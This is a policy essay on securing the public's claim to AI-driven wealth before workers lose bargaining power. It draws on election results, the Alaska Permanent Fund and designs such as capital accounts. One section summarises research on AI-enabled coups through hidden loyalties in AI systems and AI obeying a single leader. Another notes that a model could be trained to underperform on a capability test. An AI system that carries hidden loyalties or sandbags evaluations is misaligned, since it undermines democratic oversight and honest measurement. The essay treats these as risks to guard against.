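Suppose 100 owners each owe $10 million a year in tax. The tax office can impose a $15 million fine on anyone who doesn't pay, but only if at least half of the owners pay, because their taxes fund it. An owner who expects the others to pay will pay too, because the tax is less than the fine. But if owners expect each other to refuse, they will all refuse, because the office won't have the money to collect fines. Both outcomes are stable, and if everyone refuses, the owners together keep $1 billion a year.

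Trammell and Ho see why people might want a stronger guarantee than a carefully constructed game among the wealthy. By the same logic, if each robot owner cooperated only with others who gave, owners could support everyone through annual gifts. Nobody proposes relying on that arrangement, which a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could end. People who live on transfers lack the leverage of workers who can strike and cause owners losses whichever outcome the owners settle on.

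Voters can elect a government that funds the tax office whether or not the owners agree. The objection therefore depends on how well the vote protects people who have little else to bargain with.

### Are pensioners a fair test?

Pensioners have advantages that displaced workers might lack. They spent decades paying into the system, so they and others regard their pensions as earned. They also vote at high rates. According to the Census Bureau, 76% of Americans aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 election, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. Many pensioners have working relatives who would have to support them if their pensions stopped. Almost every worker also expects to be old one day, but the owner of an AI company doesn't expect to become a displaced worker.

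American benefits are less generous to people without these advantages. Supplemental Security Income goes to poor people who are old or disabled and requires no work history. In 2026 it paid a single person at most $994 a month, less than half of the roughly $2,070 that the average retired worker received from Social Security. Both benefits rise with prices. Cash aid for poor families does not, and most of its recipients are children, who can't vote. In 1996, Congress turned that aid into state grants totaling about $16.5 billion a year and never adjusted the total for inflation, which had cut its value by about half by 2026.

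These groups differ in other ways too. Many voters resent paying parents who they think could work, and they might resent displaced workers less if no jobs existed. The first generation that AI displaced would also resemble pensioners in having worked, paid taxes and voted for years. Their children might never hold a job, so pensioners are a weaker guide to how a democracy would treat them.

Nearly three workers now pay into Social Security for each person who draws from it, but in a highly automated economy, recipients could far outnumber the owners who supported them. That would give recipients more voting power, but each owner would gain much more from ending the payments.

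### How much unemployment it takes

Votes also help only if people use them to make up for lost economic leverage. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, published by Free Systems in May 2026, the political scientist Andrew Hall argued that Americans were anxious about AI but had not yet begun a real backlash, which by his definition includes concrete demands for punitive policies. He predicted that the backlash would begin once unemployment rose by at least two percentage points and there was a clear public narrative that AI was to blame.

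Hall bases the figure on estimates of how the economy affects presidential elections. In recent elections, each one-point rise in unemployment predicts a loss of about one point in the incumbent party's share of the vote. A two-point rise before the 2028 election could therefore reduce the Republican share by about two points, enough to have turned Donald Trump's 2024 victory into a defeat. If unemployment rose by five or six points, as in the Great Recession, Hall would expect an overwhelming Republican defeat.

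Hall calls the two-point threshold arbitrary and admits he is speculating. The estimates come mostly from periods when unemployment rose as growth slowed, so they may not apply to a boom that destroys jobs. The reaction could also spread well beyond the unemployed. Hall cites research by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the national economy by how people like themselves are doing. Someone with a secure job might change their vote because a neighbor was laid off or a daughter couldn't find a first job.

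In the earlier unemployment example, the rate is two percentage points higher by month 19, and a 10% trigger would not fire for another 13 months. Voters could demand help well before then, which supports the objection. But they might have to wait up to two years for the next congressional election, and a vote against the party in power doesn't specify a tax or a payment. If premise 4 is right, workers would lose leverage while unemployment barely moved, so Hall's threshold might give no warning.

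### The 2026 midterms

Some voters acted without waiting for job losses. On November 3, 2026, when unemployment was near 4%, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centers. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that voters approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 that would have supported them. Results differed little between Democratic and Republican areas. Democrats also won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says opposition to data centers helped shape key races.

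It is harder to tell how much AI affected the congressional results. In a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. Both can be true, because many people can care about an issue that very few consider their main concern. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 AI "boosters" among 15 defeated House Republicans. That is weak evidence without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, since the party's members tended to support data centers anyway.

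These results only partly contradict Hall. Local bans are concrete and punitive, and they came without a two-point rise in unemployment. But Hall mentions an argument that opposition to data centers is more about unwelcome construction nearby than about AI, and many voters did complain about electricity bills and water. Blocking a data center also gives nobody a share of AI's profits. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns during the midterms, said that policymakers did not yet have robust answers to workers' fears.

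Demands in Congress also grew after May, when Hall found no state or federal bill proposing populist measures to address the prospect of vast displacement. In August, Casar introduced his tax on AI companies. In September, he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Neither bill has become law.

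Polls show broad support for government action on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a September survey of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to protecting American workers. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. *AI, the Future of Work, and the Politics of the Welfare State*, a summary of research using an OECD survey, reports that people across levels of education worry about automation, and that this worry strengthens support for a basic income or a robot tax. Support is easier to win in a survey than for a particular bill, because survey respondents don't have to choose who pays.

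### What AI companies spend on elections

Owners who can't outvote the public can try to influence whom it elects. In the 2026 elections, super PACs funded by the AI industry spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Super PACs are political groups that may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president and prominent investors back the largest network, Leading the Future, which wants light regulation. Anthropic backs the rival Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

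The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who had proposed the AI dividend. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts $21.3 million spent for or against him in a Democratic primary in New York. The money doesn't easily explain his loss in June. Public First spent almost twice as much to support him as Leading the Future spent to oppose him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

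In the general election, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." By late October, the super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

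This gives the objection some support, because the money achieved little once voters were watching and hostile. But $79 million is only 0.4% of the $20 billion a year that sharing AI's gains would cost the owners in the earlier example. They could spend ten times as much on every election and still come out far ahead if it let them avoid paying. The 2026 spending was also mainly about regulation, so it doesn't show how hard owners would fight a large tax. Such spending can also work without winning elections, if lawmakers avoid proposals that might attract it.

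### Who carries out the voters' decision

A majority that votes for redistribution still needs officials to collect the tax and soldiers and police to obey the government it elected. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers got in and voted the decree down within hours. The Constitutional Court later attributed this to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders only passively.

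AI might not hesitate in that way. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey only that person. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that a government then uses widely. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than everyone else's in weapons, strategy or cyberattacks.

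Nobody has used AI to carry out a coup, and democracies can guard against one. Davidson and colleagues recommend building AI systems that refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones. These measures must be in place before armies and ministries hand much of their work to AI. Protecting the vote as a source of bargaining power is therefore partly a safety policy, and it needs to happen as early as other safety policies.

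### Taxes on the rich and mass armies

History also gives reason to doubt that votes alone lead to heavy taxes on the rich. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries. They found that governments raised top tax rates mainly when they mobilized mass armies, above all for the two world wars, and that extending the vote made little difference by itself. The top US income tax rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918.

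Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to people's sense of fairness. When a government conscripts ordinary people while the rich stay home and profit from the war, a heavy tax on the rich seems like fair compensation. Scheve and Stasavage don't expect these conditions to return, because modern weapons have reduced the need for mass armies. AI would probably reduce that need further.

Their finding concerns taxes on the rich, but democracies pay for much of their welfare spending with broad taxes on wages and consumption. This supports the objection today. But if most income went to a small number of owners, broad taxes on wages would raise much less, and governments would need the kind of tax on the rich that has usually required a war.

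The Great Depression is an important exception. Congress raised the top rate in peacetime, from 25% to 63% in 1932, when unemployment was near its peak, and then to 79% in 1936. Hall observes, however, that the New Deal was possible partly because the financial elite had suffered losses too. In an AI boom, owners would be richer than ever when voters tried to tax them, so they could fight harder. But their gains might also strengthen the case for taxing them. People could argue that AI companies owed the public something for training their systems on its work, though nobody knows whether voters would find that as persuasive as the argument from conscription.

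### Whether a jobs crisis would crowd out safety

If policies for sharing AI's gains trigger too late, safety policy could suffer as well. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht expects job losses to dominate the politics of AI and push other concerns aside. People notice when they or their friends lose work, and it affects how they vote. Politicians are also used to promising to protect jobs. When OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate data center project in January 2025, executives promised enormous advances in science, but reporters repeatedly asked about jobs.

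Leicht's larger worry is timing. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, he expects a gap of some years between AI that can do most human work and AI that far surpasses people. Governments would have to make their most important safety decisions in those years, while mass job losses pushed politics toward crackdowns or unsustainable social programs. He thinks careful policy might then be close to impossible.

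The midterms lend this some support. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. The visible local harms of AI drew voters to the polls in dozens of places, but no comparable set of ballot measures dealt with dangerous capabilities.

Other evidence suggests the two causes can help each other. In the September poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and the same share wanted it to protect workers. Casar has sponsored both a jobs bill and a ban on superintelligence. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members worry about being replaced by AI, supported California's safety bill SB 1047. Leicht himself expects disruption to make governments more open to drastic measures, some of them prudent.

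A jobs crisis might therefore make strong safety laws more likely and careful ones less likely, though nobody has measured either effect. This is a greater concern for people who want detailed tests and graduated safeguards than for those who want AI development to stop altogether, who may not mind.

The case against late triggers also depends on earlier payments calming people down. They might calm someone who has lost a salary. But anger at data centers grew while few people had lost jobs to AI, so a program tied to unemployment would not have prevented it.

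If payments help, a distributive policy should start before the backlash and before the public loses its power to compel payment. In the unemployment example, a program triggered by the Sahm rule would make its first payments just as unemployment reached Hall's two-point threshold. With a 10% trigger, lawmakers would face angry voters for another 17 months without a program.

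## Fixing the claim early and paying later

A distributive policy can take legal effect long before it pays anyone. A worker may earn a right to a pension at 30 and collect nothing until 65. Lawmakers could likewise give people a legal claim to AI's gains while the public can still insist on one, then pay them when they need the money.

Let *s* be the date on which the claim becomes legally secure. The public needs its bargaining power to win the claim, so the deadline is now

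*s* ≤ *q*,

and the trigger, the measurement and the lead time can all come later. But the claim has to survive until then. In the earlier example of a broken promise, the owners saved $10 billion a year by refusing to pay once workers had lost their leverage. An early claim holds only if cancelling it would cost the owners more than they would save.

### Four kinds of claim

Congress could pass a benefit law now that takes effect automatically when a trigger is met. It could open capital accounts, which hold shares or other investments in people's own names, or create a public fund that owns shares on everyone's behalf. Or AI companies could sign contracts to give away part of any extraordinary profits.

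Trammell and Ho rank redistribution plans by how much control they give people over capital. Philanthropy gives them none, a basic income gives them a little (through the vote), a public fund gives them more, and personal ownership gives them the most. A company's contract ranks near philanthropy, and a benefit law ranks near a basic income. The ranking is rough, because a public fund that used its votes aggressively might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders would, but it is still a fair guide to how hard each claim would be to cancel.

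| Design | Who could cancel it | What would stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Company's contract | The company | A lawsuit, if somebody has the right to bring one |
| Benefit law | Any later Congress and president | Voters who expect the benefit |
| Public fund | A later legislature, by diverting the income or selling the shares | A constitution, if it protects the fund |
| Capital accounts | A later legislature, by taxing them; the holders, by selling | Millions of owners and the law of private property |

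A legislature can eliminate a benefit law in a single budget. A law that has never paid out is especially vulnerable because it has no recipients to defend it.

The contract has a different weakness, which is that it may be hard to enforce by the time payment is due. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to redirect some of their profits to the common good if they capture too large a share of the economy. They warn that by then the companies may be strong enough to escape the pledge, and citizens too weak to demand their share. A binding contract is better than a pledge, but only if an independent party can enforce it. If the only other signatory is a foundation that the company controls, the two can quietly rewrite the terms.

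Courts may not help much either. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines private deals over future wealth in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). The paper notes that common-law courts generally won't let people sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and that an escrow account can't hold money nobody has earned. Companies do sign profit-sharing contracts, but a promise about a windfall of unknown size, decades away, would be unusual.

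Shares avoid part of this problem because they exist today. Trammell and Ho point out that a government that owns shares receives its dividends wherever the company moves, while a tax reaches only business within the government's jurisdiction. People who hold shares personally don't need the government to pass the dividends on, but they do need the company to pay some. A company that reinvests all its profits pays no dividends, and holders of non-voting shares can't change that.

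At the far end of their scale, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some valuable equipment with a switch that can direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. Citizens could then stop production much as strikers do now, whereas every other claim on the scale relies on courts, officials or companies to honor it. They acknowledge that building such switches into critical infrastructure would carry immense risks, and they mean the idea mainly to illustrate direct control.

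### Slow and fast automation

The designs also differ in how much they would pay. Suppose a benefit law promises $12,000 a year once unemployment reaches 10%, and each person's capital account starts with $10,000. Under slow automation, people need the money after 20 years, and investments grow 5% a year. Under fast automation, they need it after 3 years, and investments grow 20% a year. People can spend 4% of an account each year without running it down.

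| Yearly payment to a person who has lost work | Slow automation | Fast automation |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit law | Nothing unless the trigger fires | $12,000 if the law survives |
| Capital account | $1,061 | $691 |
| Public fund with the same money, paying only the one person in five who has lost work | $5,307 | $3,456 |
| Company's contract | Probably nothing | Possibly a very large sum |

To pay $12,000 a year, an account would need $300,000, roughly what Norway's oil fund holds per person. The government would have to deposit about $113,000 per person today in the slow case and $174,000 in the fast one. A public fund can do more with the same money by concentrating it on people in need, but politicians then decide who qualifies.

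Anthropic accepts that capital accounts grow slowly and cannot by themselves make up for permanent job losses that come soon. It says the accounts "must start before disruption is visible" and would open them first to young adults entering the workforce and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. It would also let policymakers fund them with shares in AI companies. If those shares rose tenfold in three years, a $10,000 account would pay $4,000 a year instead of $691.

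Anthropic puts AI wealth funds in its third tier, as an option to study for when unemployment exceeds its historical peak. That timing is hard to reconcile with its reasoning about accounts. A fund opened during such a crisis would have had no time to grow and would have to buy shares after their price had risen. If an AI company's value went from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, a 5% stake would cost $500 billion instead of $50 billion. Buying early at a fair price is no bargain for the public on average, since the shares may also fall. But the shares would be worth most if AI companies grew rich, which may also be when people most needed the money.

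### Owning capital or taxing it

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares two policies a government could choose, giving people capital or taxing capital and handing out the proceeds. In its model, AI software eventually becomes abundant, and the chips and robots that run it become the scarce input. Labor keeps a stable share of income if people are still essential for some tasks, but nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital if AI can do everything.

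Spreading ownership reduces inequality in both cases, and the payments grow automatically with the capital stock. A capital tax that funds a basic income can produce the same distribution of income after tax, but only if the law makes the payment grow as fast as capital income. The paper speculates that owners would lobby for slower growth.

Small concessions each year could take away most of a basic income's value relative to average income, without any government cancelling it. Suppose average income is $80,000 and the basic income is $12,000, or 15% of that. If average income grows by 10% a year for 20 years, a payment that grows by only 5% a year falls to about 6% of average income. A payment fixed in dollars falls to about 2%.

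Token taxes, like the one in Casar's bill, do worse in the model. AI software's share of income approaches zero in the long run, and revenue from the tax falls with it. A real token tax might raise revenue for longer, because the price of a token also covers the hardware that produced it. The model shows the direction of changes but not their size, and it assumes that humans stay in control of AI.

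Personal ownership can also fail if people sell or spend their holdings too early. In the 1990s, Russia gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Forethought recounts that most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with the wealth. The redistribution paper concludes that people should not be able to transfer their holdings. Anthropic would let people withdraw money for retraining, relocation and similar expenses. That would help a displaced worker this year, but someone who emptied the account would have no claim left when wages fell further.

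Some economists would prefer to give people cash and let them buy shares if they want them. Trammell and Ho list three reasons a government might provide the capital directly. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages. Concentrated ownership can harm everyone else by giving a few people too much political influence. And a large fund can buy into private companies that small investors can't reach. The concern about political influence is the most relevant to bargaining power, because people who sell their shares weaken their neighbors' position as well as their own.

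### Alaska's dividend

Alaska fixed an early claim in 1976, when voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund. They wanted to save for the future and keep politicians from wasting the expected oil money. Nobody can spend the fund's principal without another amendment, but an ordinary law sets the formula for the yearly dividend, which gives residents about half of the fund's distributable income. The first dividend, in 1982, paid each recipient $1,000.

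The fund still has its principal. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026) values the whole fund at $91.9 billion, or about $136,000 per dividend recipient.

The dividend formula lasted until 2016. Oil revenue had collapsed, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the $1.36 billion that the legislature had approved under the formula. Each resident received $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula moved the money automatically and left the governor nothing to veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2017 in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*. It held that the constitution protects money going into the fund, but that the income coming out is subject to the yearly budget and the governor's veto, like other state revenue.

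Politicians now set the amount themselves, and Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers widely consider the old formula unaffordable. In 2026, residents received a $1,000 dividend plus $200 in energy relief. The dividend cost $674 million in total, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division. The Juneau Independent estimates that the formula, which is still law, would have paid about $3,650. In *The Friday column*, Keithley (2026) puts it at roughly $3,900 and the total shortfall at $1.8 billion. He campaigns for larger dividends, but the two estimates are close. KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026) explains that paying about $3,800 would have used up nearly half of the state's $3 billion reserve.

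The claim in the constitution has lasted 50 years, while the claim in ordinary law held for 34. The state stopped following the dividend formula even though nearly every Alaskan voter gains from the dividend. This was also a mild test, because the public hadn't lost its power to a few owners and the state spent the withheld money on public services that residents use. If an ordinary budget shortage can undo a popular benefit, a law for sharing AI's gains would be in more danger once its beneficiaries had lost their economic leverage.

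Alaska may yet close the gap. In *The fiscal amendment* (2026), Keithley reports that the governor-elect, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, plans to amend the constitution's provision on the fund and would consider protecting the dividend as part of a broader compromise. One version from 2022 would have required the legislature to pay dividends under a formula set in ordinary law, which lawmakers could have changed but not ignored. Putting the formula in the constitution would protect the dividend more strongly, but the formula would be harder to correct if it proved unaffordable.

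Amending the US Constitution takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so a national fund probably couldn't get the constitutional protection that Alaska's fund has. Personal accounts are a partial substitute. If Alaska had handed out shares in 1982, no governor could have vetoed the income from them. But many residents would have sold theirs, and children born later would have received nothing unless the state kept buying more.

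### Before anyone knows who will win

Owners might agree to an early claim because they don't yet know whether they will be among the winners. Forethought makes this argument with an example in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, or they could agree now to take 5,000 each.

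Forethought assumes that each side values every tenfold increase in resources equally. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser one, a difference of four tenfold increases. To each side, an even chance of winning is therefore worth two tenfold increases, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would guarantee each side 5,000. Since the two sides together would accept anything above 200 units, the other 9,800 are the gain from making a deal.

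That gain shrinks as the winner becomes clearer.

| Favorite's chance of winning | Gain from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

Suppose two sides have even odds today, but news next year will make one of them a 90% favorite, and neither knows which. If they wait for the news, they are certain to lose more than a third of the gain from a deal. At odds of 99 to 1, a deal is still possible, but the favorite would insist on at least 91% of the resources.

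The same logic applies to AI companies, although less neatly. If a company sees a 5% chance of earning a $1 trillion windfall, promising the public a fifth of it costs the company $10 billion on average. Once the company has won, the promise costs $200 billion. Getting a company to sign is therefore much easier early on, but the winner will later have a much stronger reason to break its promise. The public would need signatures from every plausible winner, because a company that earns no windfall would owe nothing.

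The result also depends on how much the parties dislike risk. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would value the gamble at about 5,000 units and gain nothing from a deal. Investors who own a little of every AI company may be almost as indifferent to risk, because they will profit whichever company wins. They would have a reason to buy this insurance only if they feared losing all their holdings at once, for example through a revolt or a harsh tax.

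Forethought acknowledges that a side that pulls ahead would have a strong reason to break the deal. It suggests that two great powers could grow in step and monitor each other, so that neither got far enough ahead to do so safely. The public has no obvious equivalent to this safeguard. Shares come closest, because their holders already have what the deal promised and don't have to wait for the winner to pay.

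### Starting the claim with a capability trigger

A legislature could use a capability trigger to create the claim and keep an economic trigger for the payments.

Suppose it takes a year to move shares into people's accounts. In the earlier unemployment example, a capability trigger would fire when the AI system appears in month 0, and people would own the shares by month 12, just as adoption began. Unemployment reaches 10% only in month 32, and the data take another month to arrive, so with an unemployment trigger people wouldn't own the shares until month 45. If employers can use AI as a threat before they adopt it, workers could have lost much of their leverage by then.

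False alarms would do less damage in policies for sharing AI's gains than in safety policy, where they can delay useful products. If a share transfer proves unnecessary, the recipients still have the shares. The previous owners lose wealth, and investment suffers if investors come to expect further transfers. Lawmakers could therefore set a low threshold for triggering the transfer.

Choosing the test is difficult because a model can do well on a set of office tasks and still fail to replace anyone. A company that would owe shares if its model passed would also have a reason to delay the test or train the model to do badly, so an independent evaluator would have to run it. A capability trigger is also a poor way to start monthly benefits, because many of the first recipients would still have their jobs.

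Anthropic's accounts don't need a trigger, and starting them today is safer if lawmakers can agree to it. A capability trigger is useful mainly for winning over people who doubt that AI will become that capable.

### Settling too soon

A settlement fixed early may be designed for a future that doesn't happen. Andrew Hall, writing for Free Systems, recalls that educated people in the 1960s were certain that a "population bomb" would be the defining issue of the age. He thinks plans for mass unemployment could prove just as mistaken. Even if AI does cause large job losses, they may be temporary or permanent, and Anthropic notes that the two call for different policies. Some measures that help in a temporary shock could make a permanent one worse by tying income more closely to employment when people need other sources of income.

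When nobody knows how large AI's gains will be, a claim to a share works better than a claim to a fixed amount. If the public owns 10% of the AI companies and AI disappoints, the stake will be worth little, but the companies will also owe little. A promise of $12,000 per person would be hard to fund in that case, and might be a very small sum if AI made the economy ten times larger. Lawmakers could fix the public's share now and let later voters decide whether to take it as cash, services or further investment.

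Forethought worries most that people will make enormous decisions before they understand them. It considers limiting the share of their future wealth that people can commit (to 10%, for instance) and agreeing to review a deal after a set period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But a side that has grown stronger by the time of the review can demand better terms. If the public expects to be the weaker side, it should be wary of agreeing to renegotiate its share.

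Hall's deeper objection is about legitimacy. He argues that major American social contracts came out of conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from sit-down strikes, the populist senator Huey Long, and the Townsend movement, which demanded old-age pensions. Hall compares a social contract that AI companies draft in advance to a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't started. The people it affects have not organized or decided what they want. They may take the offer and ask for more, or reject it.

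This objection is strongest against company contracts and weakest against laws that an elected Congress passes. It also assumes that the affected people will still be able to bargain when the negotiation starts. Roosevelt's strikers could stop production, but if premise 4 is right, workers who wait until they have organized around mass job losses may lack that power. An early claim can then serve as a minimum, provided that the people who accept it keep the right to demand more.

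Hall supports some advance commitments. He wants AI companies to concentrate on measuring AI's effects, and he favors "self-activating triggers" that would commit them to share profits and compensate people for lost jobs if unemployment rose by a certain amount. These triggers separate the claim from the payment, but Hall favors them because he wants to avoid drastic action based on bad predictions, whereas the argument about leverage is about whether anyone will honor the commitment. A trigger that meets Hall's concern could still fail if the law behind it were as easy to override as Alaska's dividend formula.

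### Why safeguards can't wait for a payment date

Policies for sharing AI's gains can set people's claims early and pay out later, because late money can still make up for lost income. A secure claim also has some value before the money arrives, since people can plan around it and sometimes borrow against it.

A safety policy can't delay protection the way a gain-sharing policy can delay payment. Lawmakers can pass the law, set aside the money and hire the staff in advance, but none of this protects anyone from a catastrophe until the safeguard works.

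Suppose Congress guaranteed, in a law that nobody could repeal, that every developer's model weights would be safe from foreign spies in three years. If a dangerous model appeared after one year, spies would have two years to copy it, and they would keep any copy they made even if the guarantee was met on time.
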